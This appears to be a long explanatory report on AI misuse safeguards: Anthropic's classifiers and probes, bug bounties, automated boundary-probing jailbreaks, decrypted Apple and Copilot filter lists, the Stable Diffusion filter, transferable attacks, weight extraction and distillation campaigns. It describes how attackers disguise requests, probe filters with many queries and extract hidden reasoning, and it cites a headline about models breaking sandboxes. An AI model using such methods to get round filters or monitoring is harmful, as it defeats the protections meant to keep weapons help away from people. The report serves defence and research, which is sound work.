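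Anthropic has kept adjusting how much its filters block. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company reduced biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85%. It continued to bar subjects such as virology and toxicology, which are useful for both medicine and weapons. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before, which would mean that most of the blocks it removed were false alarms.

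Fable's filters still block most biology research tasks and high-risk security work, including some that defenders need. When a filter blocks a request, an older Claude model answers it instead. This makes false alarms less disruptive, and the older model should be less able to help someone who intends harm.

### Inviting people to attack the filters

Anthropic has tested its filters through bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people to test the prototype filters, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one way of phrasing requests that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

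Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing. One reported attempt seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter flagged an answer. Testers need to attack the whole system because the software can be too slow to stop an answer that the filter has correctly flagged.

The result was encouraging, but it came from the version that refused 44% of traffic, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the attacks to compare the layers of protection. About 16% succeeded against a model without refusal training and 14% against the ordinary refusing model. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the output filter reduced it further to 0.5%. The starting rate was low partly because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to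 get them past the filters. Even so, the filters blocked many more attacks than refusal training did.

In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public test in which people tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four people then did, one with a universal jailbreak, and they shared $55,000 in prizes.

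The participants had two advantages that real attackers would lack. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it would normally repair weaknesses as it found them. On the other hand, a real attacker could spend longer than a week and wouldn't report what worked.

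The technology blogger Simon Willison criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks. He said a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend this focus, arguing that a novice needs reliable help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong. They model an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

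That calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally difficult, and it leaves out anything the attacker could learn elsewhere. It also assumes the attacker needs help with every step. An expert stuck on one step might need only one answer, so Willison's criticism matters more in that case.

### Checking the question and answer together

Anthropic's original output filter checked only the model's answer. Attackers learned to scatter a request through harmless text and have the model disguise its reply, so that the answer looked innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's solution, a filter that scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

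Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of filters, and 2 in 226,000 against the new filter. At the old rate they would have found about four, so an improvement is plausible, but the evidence rests on very few cases. The new filter also cost 50% more to run.

Anthropic reduced the computation that filtering requires by checking in two stages. A lightweight check screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger filter. The first check can be oversensitive because it doesn't block anything on its own.

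In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe, a small formula that uses the activations the main model has already calculated. For each token it computes

> p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w gives each activation a weight, and b shifts the total up or down. The function σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate filter would need about 8 billion.

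The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it. A harmful answer can also share its opening paragraph with a safe one and only later turn to dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would raise the probe's score on the shared opening, because half the examples containing it would be labelled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues therefore concentrate the training on the parts of each answer where the probe's score is highest. The probe can then give the opening a low score without a penalty, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer is penalised heavily.

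When the probe's score is high enough, the larger filter also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving them nearly equal weight. This happened with about 5.5% of ordinary traffic. The combination works better than either filter alone because the two filters tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

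| Filters | Computing cost relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair, input and output scored separately | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer scored together | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The filters' compute use improved the most. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 research, but in their own measurements the older pair of filters refused only 0.073%, so false alarms fell only modestly.

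Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. One may still exist, since no one in the bounty programme found one for the earlier two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also filters biology requests in two stages. A fast topic filter checks whether the content is about biology, and if it is, a second filter that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first check looks for harmful exchanges instead of a subject. Recognising a subject is probably easier, but it means running the second filter on harmless requests such as homework about cells. If someone disguises a biology question well enough that the topic filter misses it, the second filter never examines it.

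### What a block reveals

Providers keep a filter's score private, but users can usually tell whether it blocked their request. Someone typing requests by hand learns little from this, but software can collect hundreds of thousands of these results and use them to work out the boundary between what the filter blocks and what it allows.

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that automated probing had defeated Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters. The probing took about 660,000 queries and $330 for Anthropic's filters and 800,000 queries and $210 for OpenAI's, using accounts that were exempt from bans.

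The low prices cover only the queries. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Both companies have since introduced countermeasures. The institute doubts that better filters would be enough by themselves and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests.

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) reported in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that they had imitated the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for less than $85, with a match of more than 92% on a test of their rules. It isn't clear that they copied a filter, because they trained their imitation on the chatbots' own answers and ratings and tested it with a multiple-choice questionnaire about ethical values. A chatbot can answer such questions from its training, without a separate filter.

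A copy of a chatbot's judgement wouldn't necessarily predict what a filter on the same service would block. The imitation also matched ChatGPT less closely in practice than on the questionnaire. On one measure of harmful text, where lower is safer, ChatGPT scored 0.025 and the imitation scored 0.201.

Yao and colleagues suggest giving vaguer responses to suspicious requests and changing the rules over time. But when responses are vague, honest users can't tell a false alarm from a poor answer. Switching to an older model doesn't entirely hide the block if the provider announces the switch or the user notices a difference in quality.

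Changing the filter is more practical. Anthropic brought back Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart Mythos 5 in July 2026 with a new filter. In more than 99% of cases, the filter blocked the jailbreak that had led to US export controls, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. But an attacker can repeat a method that usually fails, so the provider also has to identify users who keep trying.

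### Counting attempts by account

A provider can count the requests that reach its servers, which is harder with filters like Apple's that run on a customer's own device. If the filter had flagged half of the 660,000 queries in the institute's test of Anthropic's system, and Anthropic had closed each account after 100 flags, the test would have produced 330,000 flags and used up 3,300 accounts. Besides spending $330 on queries, an attacker would have needed thousands of email addresses, phone numbers or payment cards, depending on what the provider asks for.

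This would stop most individuals but not necessarily a large organisation. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic uncovered used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The provider therefore has to compare accounts as well as count flags. If thousands of new accounts send slightly different versions of one request, the provider can close them all at once, long before each reaches its limit.

A stricter limit of 10 flags per account would raise the attacker's requirement to 33,000, but more legitimate users would also lose their accounts. If the filter wrongly flagged one in 20 of a biologist's requests, the biologist would lose the account after about 200 requests, compared with 2,000 under the looser limit. A provider can reduce these mistaken closures by having staff review accounts first, or by counting only flags within a short period.

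Account-level monitoring can also use signals that the user never sees. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After Claude answers, the software adds a short instruction asking it to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may have been harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

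On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, more expensive classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. The false-alarm rate was 1%, so a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms. That would be far too many for blocking, but it is more manageable when staff can start with the most urgent cases. The assessments have already uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

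These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* adds that the assessments can miss misuse when someone deliberately tries to evade safeguards. The assessments don't block anything, but users never receive the results, so someone probing the system can't use them to adjust the next request.

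Monitoring is harder when a business doesn't want the provider to keep its conversations. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened for public trial on 23 November 2026. The customer stores its own data, while automated software looks for patterns of misuse across multiple requests. If it finds one, the customer's security team reviews the conversations and reports back.

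Anthropic receives information such as the type of harm and the status of the case, but can't read the requests or answers. The approach could help with attacks like one Anthropic described in September, where several AI agents divided up an operation against roughly 50 organisations so that no single request revealed the whole plan. It should work well when a criminal has taken over an honest company's account, but less well when the customer is the attacker, because the people reviewing the evidence would have a reason to dismiss it.

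### Checking identities and paying for reports

A vaccine researcher and someone who wants a weapon may ask the same question, so a filter has trouble telling them apart. Checking who is asking can help. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security reports that organisations can apply to use Mythos through two verification programmes, one for security work and one for life sciences.

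Anthropic can also restrict what a model is used for instead of who can use it. Business customers outside the security programme don't have general access to Mythos 5.2, but they can use it through a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone fixes them.

Identity checks don't remove the need for monitoring. A criminal can steal a verified account, and an approved employee can misuse one.

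Bug bounties help a developer find weaknesses it hasn't thought of. They pay people who enjoy breaking systems to do so legally, and the developer can train its filters on their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first programme, a small amount for a company that might otherwise learn of a flaw from an attacker.

But participants work towards whatever earns the prize. In the first programme, the most successful reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, while others got very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected terms. Anthropic also paid for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to look for anything more complete. A bounty in which nobody wins the top prize is therefore weaker evidence that the filters hold than the hours spent on it suggest.

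### How much ability survives a jailbreak

Filters can make an attack less useful even when they fail to stop it. To get past them, people often disguise their requests in complicated ways, so the model has to decode the request as well as answer it. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one disguise and to 32.3% under another.

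Researchers at Anthropic found in May 2026 that stronger models lose much less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, mostly using attacks by experienced testers. They used five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mainly in biology, as a stand-in for harmful ones, and calculated the loss as

> loss = (score without the jailbreak − score with it) ÷ score without the jailbreak

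The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it had the most time to reason. Opus 4.6 with the jailbreaks still outscored Sonnet 4.5 without them on every test. One reason weaker models lost more is that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used codes, which those models often failed to decipher.

Jailbreaks interfered more with reasoning than with recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment, some jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40% when a version of Opus 4.6 acted as an agent on a longer task. A jailbroken model may therefore do worse on a long project than its multiple-choice scores suggest.

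But an attacker can choose the best method, so the average isn't much protection. The UK AI Security Institute's method reduced Opus 4.6's scores by only 2%. Making that attack better at evading the filters didn't reduce the model's ability any further. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe to release.

A filter that was good enough for one model may therefore be inadequate for the next, because anyone who gets past it gains more. When Anthropic delayed training its next model in late November 2026, it also announced a hold on the general release of new leading models. BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the hold will last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Amodei argues that whether anyone can misuse a model for a cyberattack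 or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how developers test them. Scripps News reports that he described the resulting delays as costly. The hold applies to new models, so Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier, still relies on the existing filters.

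## What can be learned from filters and instructions that ship with a product?

Outsiders can probe a filter on a company's server only by sending it requests. When a product installs its filters or instructions on the customer's device, the customer may be able to read them. Companies often encrypt or scramble these files, but the device must still be able to use them, so a determined customer can usually work out what they contain. So far, people have recovered mostly word lists and written instructions. These have exposed gaps in simple filters but reveal little about safeguards that run on a server.

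### How Apple protects the model on its devices

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's phones, tablets and computers, does much of its work on the device itself. Apple (2025) describes a language model with about 3 billion weights that runs on the device and a larger one that runs on Apple's servers. Apple rounded most of the small model's weights to 2 bits each, so they take up roughly 750 megabytes. It designed the small model for tasks such as summarising text, and doesn't intend it as a chatbot with general knowledge.

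Apple removed profanity and unsafe material from its language model's training data and trained separate guardrail models to intercept harmful prompts. Apps reach the model through the operating system, which applies basic safety checks to requests and answers. In *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, RSAC, which hosts a large security conference, concluded that neither users nor apps seem able to read the model's weights. Because Apple has published few details, RSAC inferred that every request and answer passes through a filter.

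These filters and instructions arrive as ordinary system files. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* counted 23 sealed disk images, mostly for Apple Intelligence, in macOS 15.5. Two have names that identify them as safety guardrails, one for language and one for code. The computer checks each image's cryptographic seal before loading it, which would reveal any change to the contents. The seal doesn't hide the contents, so keeping them secret also requires encryption.

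*macOS 15.1 Beta 1* (Willison, August 2024) reported that a Reddit user had found what looked like Apple's system prompts stored as readable text in a test version of macOS. One instructed a model to label requests for pictures as safe or unsafe and listed 12 unsafe categories, including drugs, gore and weapons. Willison expected people to trick this filter easily. The list probably helped them little, because most of the categories are easy to guess.

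Some of Apple's smaller models are still readable. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 files from single-purpose models, such as those that sort text messages, and found unencrypted weights in 368, although some of these passed only a weak test for readable weights. The researchers then ran more than 82,000 tests on their own equipment. Small changes to the text reversed one message filter's verdict on 13 of 20 messages. Many of the files were identical across Apple products, so a weakness found on one device would also affect others.

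Apple declined three reports from the group because the problems didn't cross what it considers a security boundary. None of the reports was about readable weights, and the study didn't cover the main language model.

### The filter rules published in 2025

In July 2025 a developer published decrypted filter files from Apple Intelligence. The announcement was among the ten most popular posts of 7 July on the discussion site Hacker News, according to Hacker News Highlights' *7.7.25* (2025).

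People who looked through the files described lists of words and phrases. In a Hacker News discussion started by the user trebligdivad, readers mentioned terms about death, race and immigration, the names of politicians, and rules for capitalising Apple's brand names. *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, also mentions slurs and insults. Apple had separate lists for different features and languages.

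These are readers' impressions, and the readers disagreed about what the lists were for. One thought the terms about death would stop the AI from summarising news and emails on the subject. Another thought the files included limits on what the image generator would draw. The word lists also don't show how Apple's guardrail models work, because the models' decisions depend on learned weights.

One Tildes reader noticed that the Danish list for suggested email replies banned the same racial and immigration terms as the American one, in translation. The reader would have expected words more typical of Danish prejudice, and concluded that Apple mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity in the United States. The list alone doesn't establish that motive, since translating an existing list is also the easiest way to add a language. Either way, a reader who knew Denmark could spot a gap that Apple had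 apparently missed.

Word lists miss new slang. A Hacker News reader pointed out, for example, that Apple's list lacked a common online euphemism for death. Word lists can also block harmless requests. In August 2026 an app developer reported, in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, that a test version of iOS 27 had blocked a question about the snooker player Judd Trump. The developer didn't establish why, but a filter that reacts to the US president's surname would explain it.

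In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, an app developer complained that error messages didn't show what had triggered the filter, so developers had to guess. Apple's staff apologised for the false alarms and pointed developers to a looser mode for tasks such as summarising news articles.

### The RSAC attack

RSAC's researchers attacked Apple's on-device language model by combining two known weaknesses. They succeeded 76% of the time when tested on 100 random prompts. They used the same interface that apps use and didn't need to alter the model's weights.

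In the example RSAC published, the model insulted its user. An attack could do more harm in an app that lets the model handle private data. RSAC warned that an attacker might be able to reach health records in a fitness app or family videos in an editing app. Such attacks endanger the device's owner, who may not want to bypass anything.

RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were already using apps that exposed them to the attack. It based the estimate on the number of reviews in Apple's app store. The tenfold range comes entirely from its assumption that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write a review.

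On 15 October 2025, RSAC told Apple about the attack, and Apple added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC has seen no evidence that attackers used the method. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists two other changes in version 26.4: a new on-device model and guardrails that block harmless content less often. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which change stopped the attack, or whether a variation would still work.

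Unlike a company that filters on its own servers, Apple has to wait for people to install an update, and devices without the update keep the weakness. The delay will matter more as the models on these devices improve. In June 2026 Apple announced an on-device model with 20 billion weights for its most capable hardware.

### GitHub Copilot and Stable Diffusion

GitHub shipped a hidden list before Apple did, and outsiders worked that one out too. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that the programming assistant GitHub Copilot came with a coded list of 1,170 words, which it used to screen both requests and suggestions. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list included offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

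GitHub had stored each word as a hash, a code that software can easily calculate from the word but can't easily turn back into it. Hashing protects a list of offensive words much less than it protects a long random password, because people can guess likely words and check whether the hashes match, but can't try every possible password. Dolan-Gavitt called the filter "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to save the company from embarrassment.

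Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights the company Stability AI published in August 2022, had a more elaborate filter with the same problem. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out how it operated from the published code. The filter used CLIP, a model that converts pictures and words into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a phrase that describes it. It compared each new picture with 17 stored lists, one for each unwanted concept, and blacked the picture out if

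> cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ for any i from 1 to 17

Here v is the picture's list of numbers, cᵢ is the list for concept i, and tᵢ is the threshold for that concept. The cosine approaches 1 as the two lists become more alike. If a picture came close to any of three further concepts, the filter became stricter by lowering all 17 thresholds.

The developers had published the numbers but not the words they represented. As with Copilot, the possible words were easy to guess. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual, so the filter did nothing to stop violent or gory pictures. The three special concepts described children and made the filter stricter about sexual pictures of them.

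The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden. CLIP had apparently placed Trump's picture close to one of the unwanted concepts, an association that would not be evident from a list of banned words.

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers accepted this as a valid reason but thought the disadvantages outweighed it. An app developer might reasonably have assumed that a "safety filter" covered violence, and therefore not added another filter. Secrecy was much less of an obstacle to people who wanted forbidden pictures, because anyone running the model at home could leave the filter out.

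### The Claude Code leak

On 30 March 2026 Anthropic published an update to Claude Code that accidentally included a file for translating the program's scrambled code back into its original form. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the file exposed nearly 2,000 source files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic withdrew the update, blamed a packaging error, and said the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. By then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

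SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the leaked code showed how the program directs Claude's work, connects it to other tools and carries out its actions. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) adds that the leak exposed system prompts and unreleased features. Someone looking for weaknesses could therefore read the instructions that guide the model and study the software that acts on its answers.

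But reading the code didn't let anyone switch off the filters and monitoring on Anthropic's servers, or test requests against a private copy of the filters. Customers already had a scrambled copy of the program on their computers, so the leak mainly saved them the work of deciphering it.

The mistake shows how easily a company can lose a secret without a break-in. Days earlier, Fortune had reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model. One such error could defeat a safeguard that works only while its rules stay hidden.

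### Should companies keep their filters secret?

Security engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even when attackers know how it works. Rando and colleagues apply this principle to AI and trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military codes in 1883. In a well-designed code, only the key has to be secret, and users can replace it if someone steals it.

Filters don't fit this principle neatly because they have no key. Anyone with a working copy of a filter can keep trying requests until one gets through, even if the filter is well designed. Anthropic has compromised by publishing its method for building filters but keeping the trained filters on its servers, where it can count an attacker's queries.

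Some developers go further and publish the filter itself. Anyone can download and inspect Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which are both filter models. Outsiders can find gaps, such as the Stable Diffusion filter's failure to check for violence, and companies can adapt the filter to their own products. Rando and colleagues also want developers to keep a public record of known failures and provide a contact for people who find new ones.

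OpenAI's filter applies a written policy that each company supplies. The company can keep the policy private and rewrite it without retraining the filter, so the policy is a little like a secret key. But it is a weaker secret than a key because people can guess much of what a safety policy forbids.

The main argument for secrecy is that it makes attacks take more effort. In the Hacker News discussion of Apple's rules, one user compared filters to padlocks, which a skilled thief can open but which still deter opportunists. This is a reasonable defence of Apple's word lists, because few people will decrypt a system file to get a rude picture, and Apple loses little if some succeed. The argument is poor for a filter meant to stop someone building a weapon, because that person has more reason to persist. Once one person publishes the rules, everyone else can read them without repeating the work.

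Secrecy also causes problems for honest users, as the developer of the snooker app found. A company can reduce these problems by publishing the subjects a filter covers and the filter's known weaknesses, while keeping the exact rules private. Telling users why the filter blocked a request is riskier, because an attacker can use the explanation to improve the next attempt.

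## Do open or copied models weaken the guardrails of closed ones?

Outsiders can't inspect a model that stays on a company's servers, but they can study similar models that other developers have published. A weakness in a published model is sometimes present in the hosted one too. Competitors can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. This copying grew quickly in 2026, when Anthropic alone reported more than 200 million exchanges that it linked to Chinese companies copying Claude.

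### Weaknesses that several models share

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) showed that text designed to defeat the refusals of open-weight models often defeated those of hosted models too. The attack required the weights of the open models but only ordinary access to the hosted ones. Counting a request as successful if any of several texts worked, the attack succeeded about 87% of the time against GPT-3.5, about half the time against GPT-4 and 66% of the time against Google's PaLM 2, but only 2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 2. These results predate Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, so they are weak evidence of what would get through today.

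Weaknesses carry over between models because developers train on much of the same web text and teach refusal in similar ways. Some also train on other models' answers. Vicuna, one of the open models in the 2023 study, had learned from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and the researchers suspected that this was why the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models.

Angell, Brinkmann and He tested in 2025 whether jailbreaks carry over from one model to another, using 33 jailbreaks and 20 open-weight models. A jailbreak was more likely to carry over if it worked well on the first model and the two models had similar activations for harmless text. When they trained some models on others' harmless answers to make them more alike, more jailbreaks carried over. Jailbreaks in ordinary language carried over much more often than ones written in code, which seem to depend on the quirks of a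 particular model.

Copying a model can therefore also harm the original. If a company publishes a model trained on Claude's answers, people can look for weaknesses in it without Anthropic monitoring their attempts. But the copy doesn't include Claude's filters, so practising on it does little to help people get past them. Developers can also add published attacks to their adversarial training.

A hosted model can also expose another model's hidden reasoning. Models now usually reason in writing before they answer, and providers encrypt that reasoning or show customers only a summary. In early July 2026, researchers got weaker models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write out the hidden reasoning of stronger models from the same company, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. They needed only the programming interface.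 The same attacks stopped working after the researchers reported the problem.

### Recovering a small part of the weights

A model's responses can also give away some of its weights. The last layer of a language model converts a list of activations, a, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

> z = W · a

Here z is the list of scores and W is a table of weights. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, but a contains far fewer numbers, just 1,024 in one small OpenAI model. The scores can therefore vary in only 1,024 independent ways, whatever the prompt. Someone with enough of these scores can work out the length of a and reconstruct W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

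In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used the programming interface to recover the last layer of two old OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that recovering GPT-3.5's last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the method harder to use.

The last layer isn't enough to run a model, and it wouldn't help anyone remove the refusals, which *Localizing Safety Alignment* traced mainly to the middle of the network. An attacker would still have to steal the rest of the weights from the developer's computers.

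### What a copy learns

In distillation, developers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. The training makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answers. In its simplest form, it minimises this sum:

> L(θ) = −[ log p(y₁ | x₁) + log p(y₂ | x₂) + … + log p(y_N | x_N) ]

In this formula, x₁ is the first request, y₁ is the teacher's answer to it, and p is the probability that the student, with weights θ, would give that answer. N is the number of requests collected. If all the requests are about programming, no term in the sum rewards the student for refusing to help with a weapon. Someone copying the teacher can also delete any collected refusals before training.

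The student model can still learn dangerous skills from harmless answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can help a model gain biological or cyber skills even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. The company gives no figures, but the claim is plausible in cybersecurity because finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

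The teacher model's reasoning is especially valuable because it includes steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment to measure how much that reasoning helps a student model. OpenAI trained two versions of the same student on programming and defensive security tasks, one using the teacher's exact reasoning and the other using the summaries that customers see. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it was ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested.

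Copiers are likely to do that further training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from its correct answers. Reinforcement learning alone produced better results on mathematics tests than distillation alone in almost every model tested, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning was best. Distillation let a student solve a wider range of problems when given many attempts, so the later training had more correct answers to build on.

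### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were behind the 16 million exchanges it had counted. It said account data led it to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

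In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate considerably. The table combines the figures it published in February and September.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
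|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | More than 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
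| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | More than 12.1 million |

The totals don't measure how much each company learned, because the exchanges had different uses. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of one batch to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and gave those customers Claude's answers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Copying is harder to recognise in real customers' questions than in thousands of variations on one prompt.

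OpenAI has reported a smaller campaign in which more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests designed to extract hidden reasoning, mostly on 24 and 25 July 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI placed people associated with Moonshot at the centre of it but wasn't sure that all the users were working together. OpenAI didn't say how many requests succeeded.

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers rebutted similar allegations in 2025. American companies renewed those allegations in 2026. China's government has also rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

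The US government took the American companies' side in April 2026. In a memo on 23 April, the president's chief science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign organisations "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale copying, PBS News (2026) reported. The memo named no companies, according to Defense One (2026). A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to authorise sanctions against those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

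### Making copying harder

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new measures have cut the data that copiers obtain by 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three kinds of measures: restricting the movement of hidden reasoning between accounts, using a two-stage filter to block attempts to extract it, and banning or limiting accounts that keep trying. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts more expensive.

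The new restrictions also affect some honest customers. The filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers had to change their software to comply. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and doesn't know how long the measures will keep working.

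OpenAI measured its own improvements with automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. OKdiario reports that the success rate for recovering reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

Both companies have made hidden reasoning much harder to get, but this may not reduce copying by as much. Javaheri and colleagues approximated the missing reasoning of models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google using only their summaries and final answers. To find out how much the approximation lost, they ran the same test on an open model whose full reasoning they could see. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the approximations had improved about as much as those trained on the actual reasoning. The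 students were small, with no more than 3 billion weights, so the result may not hold for a leading model. But in OpenAI's own experiment, exact reasoning also gave the student only a limited advantage after further training.

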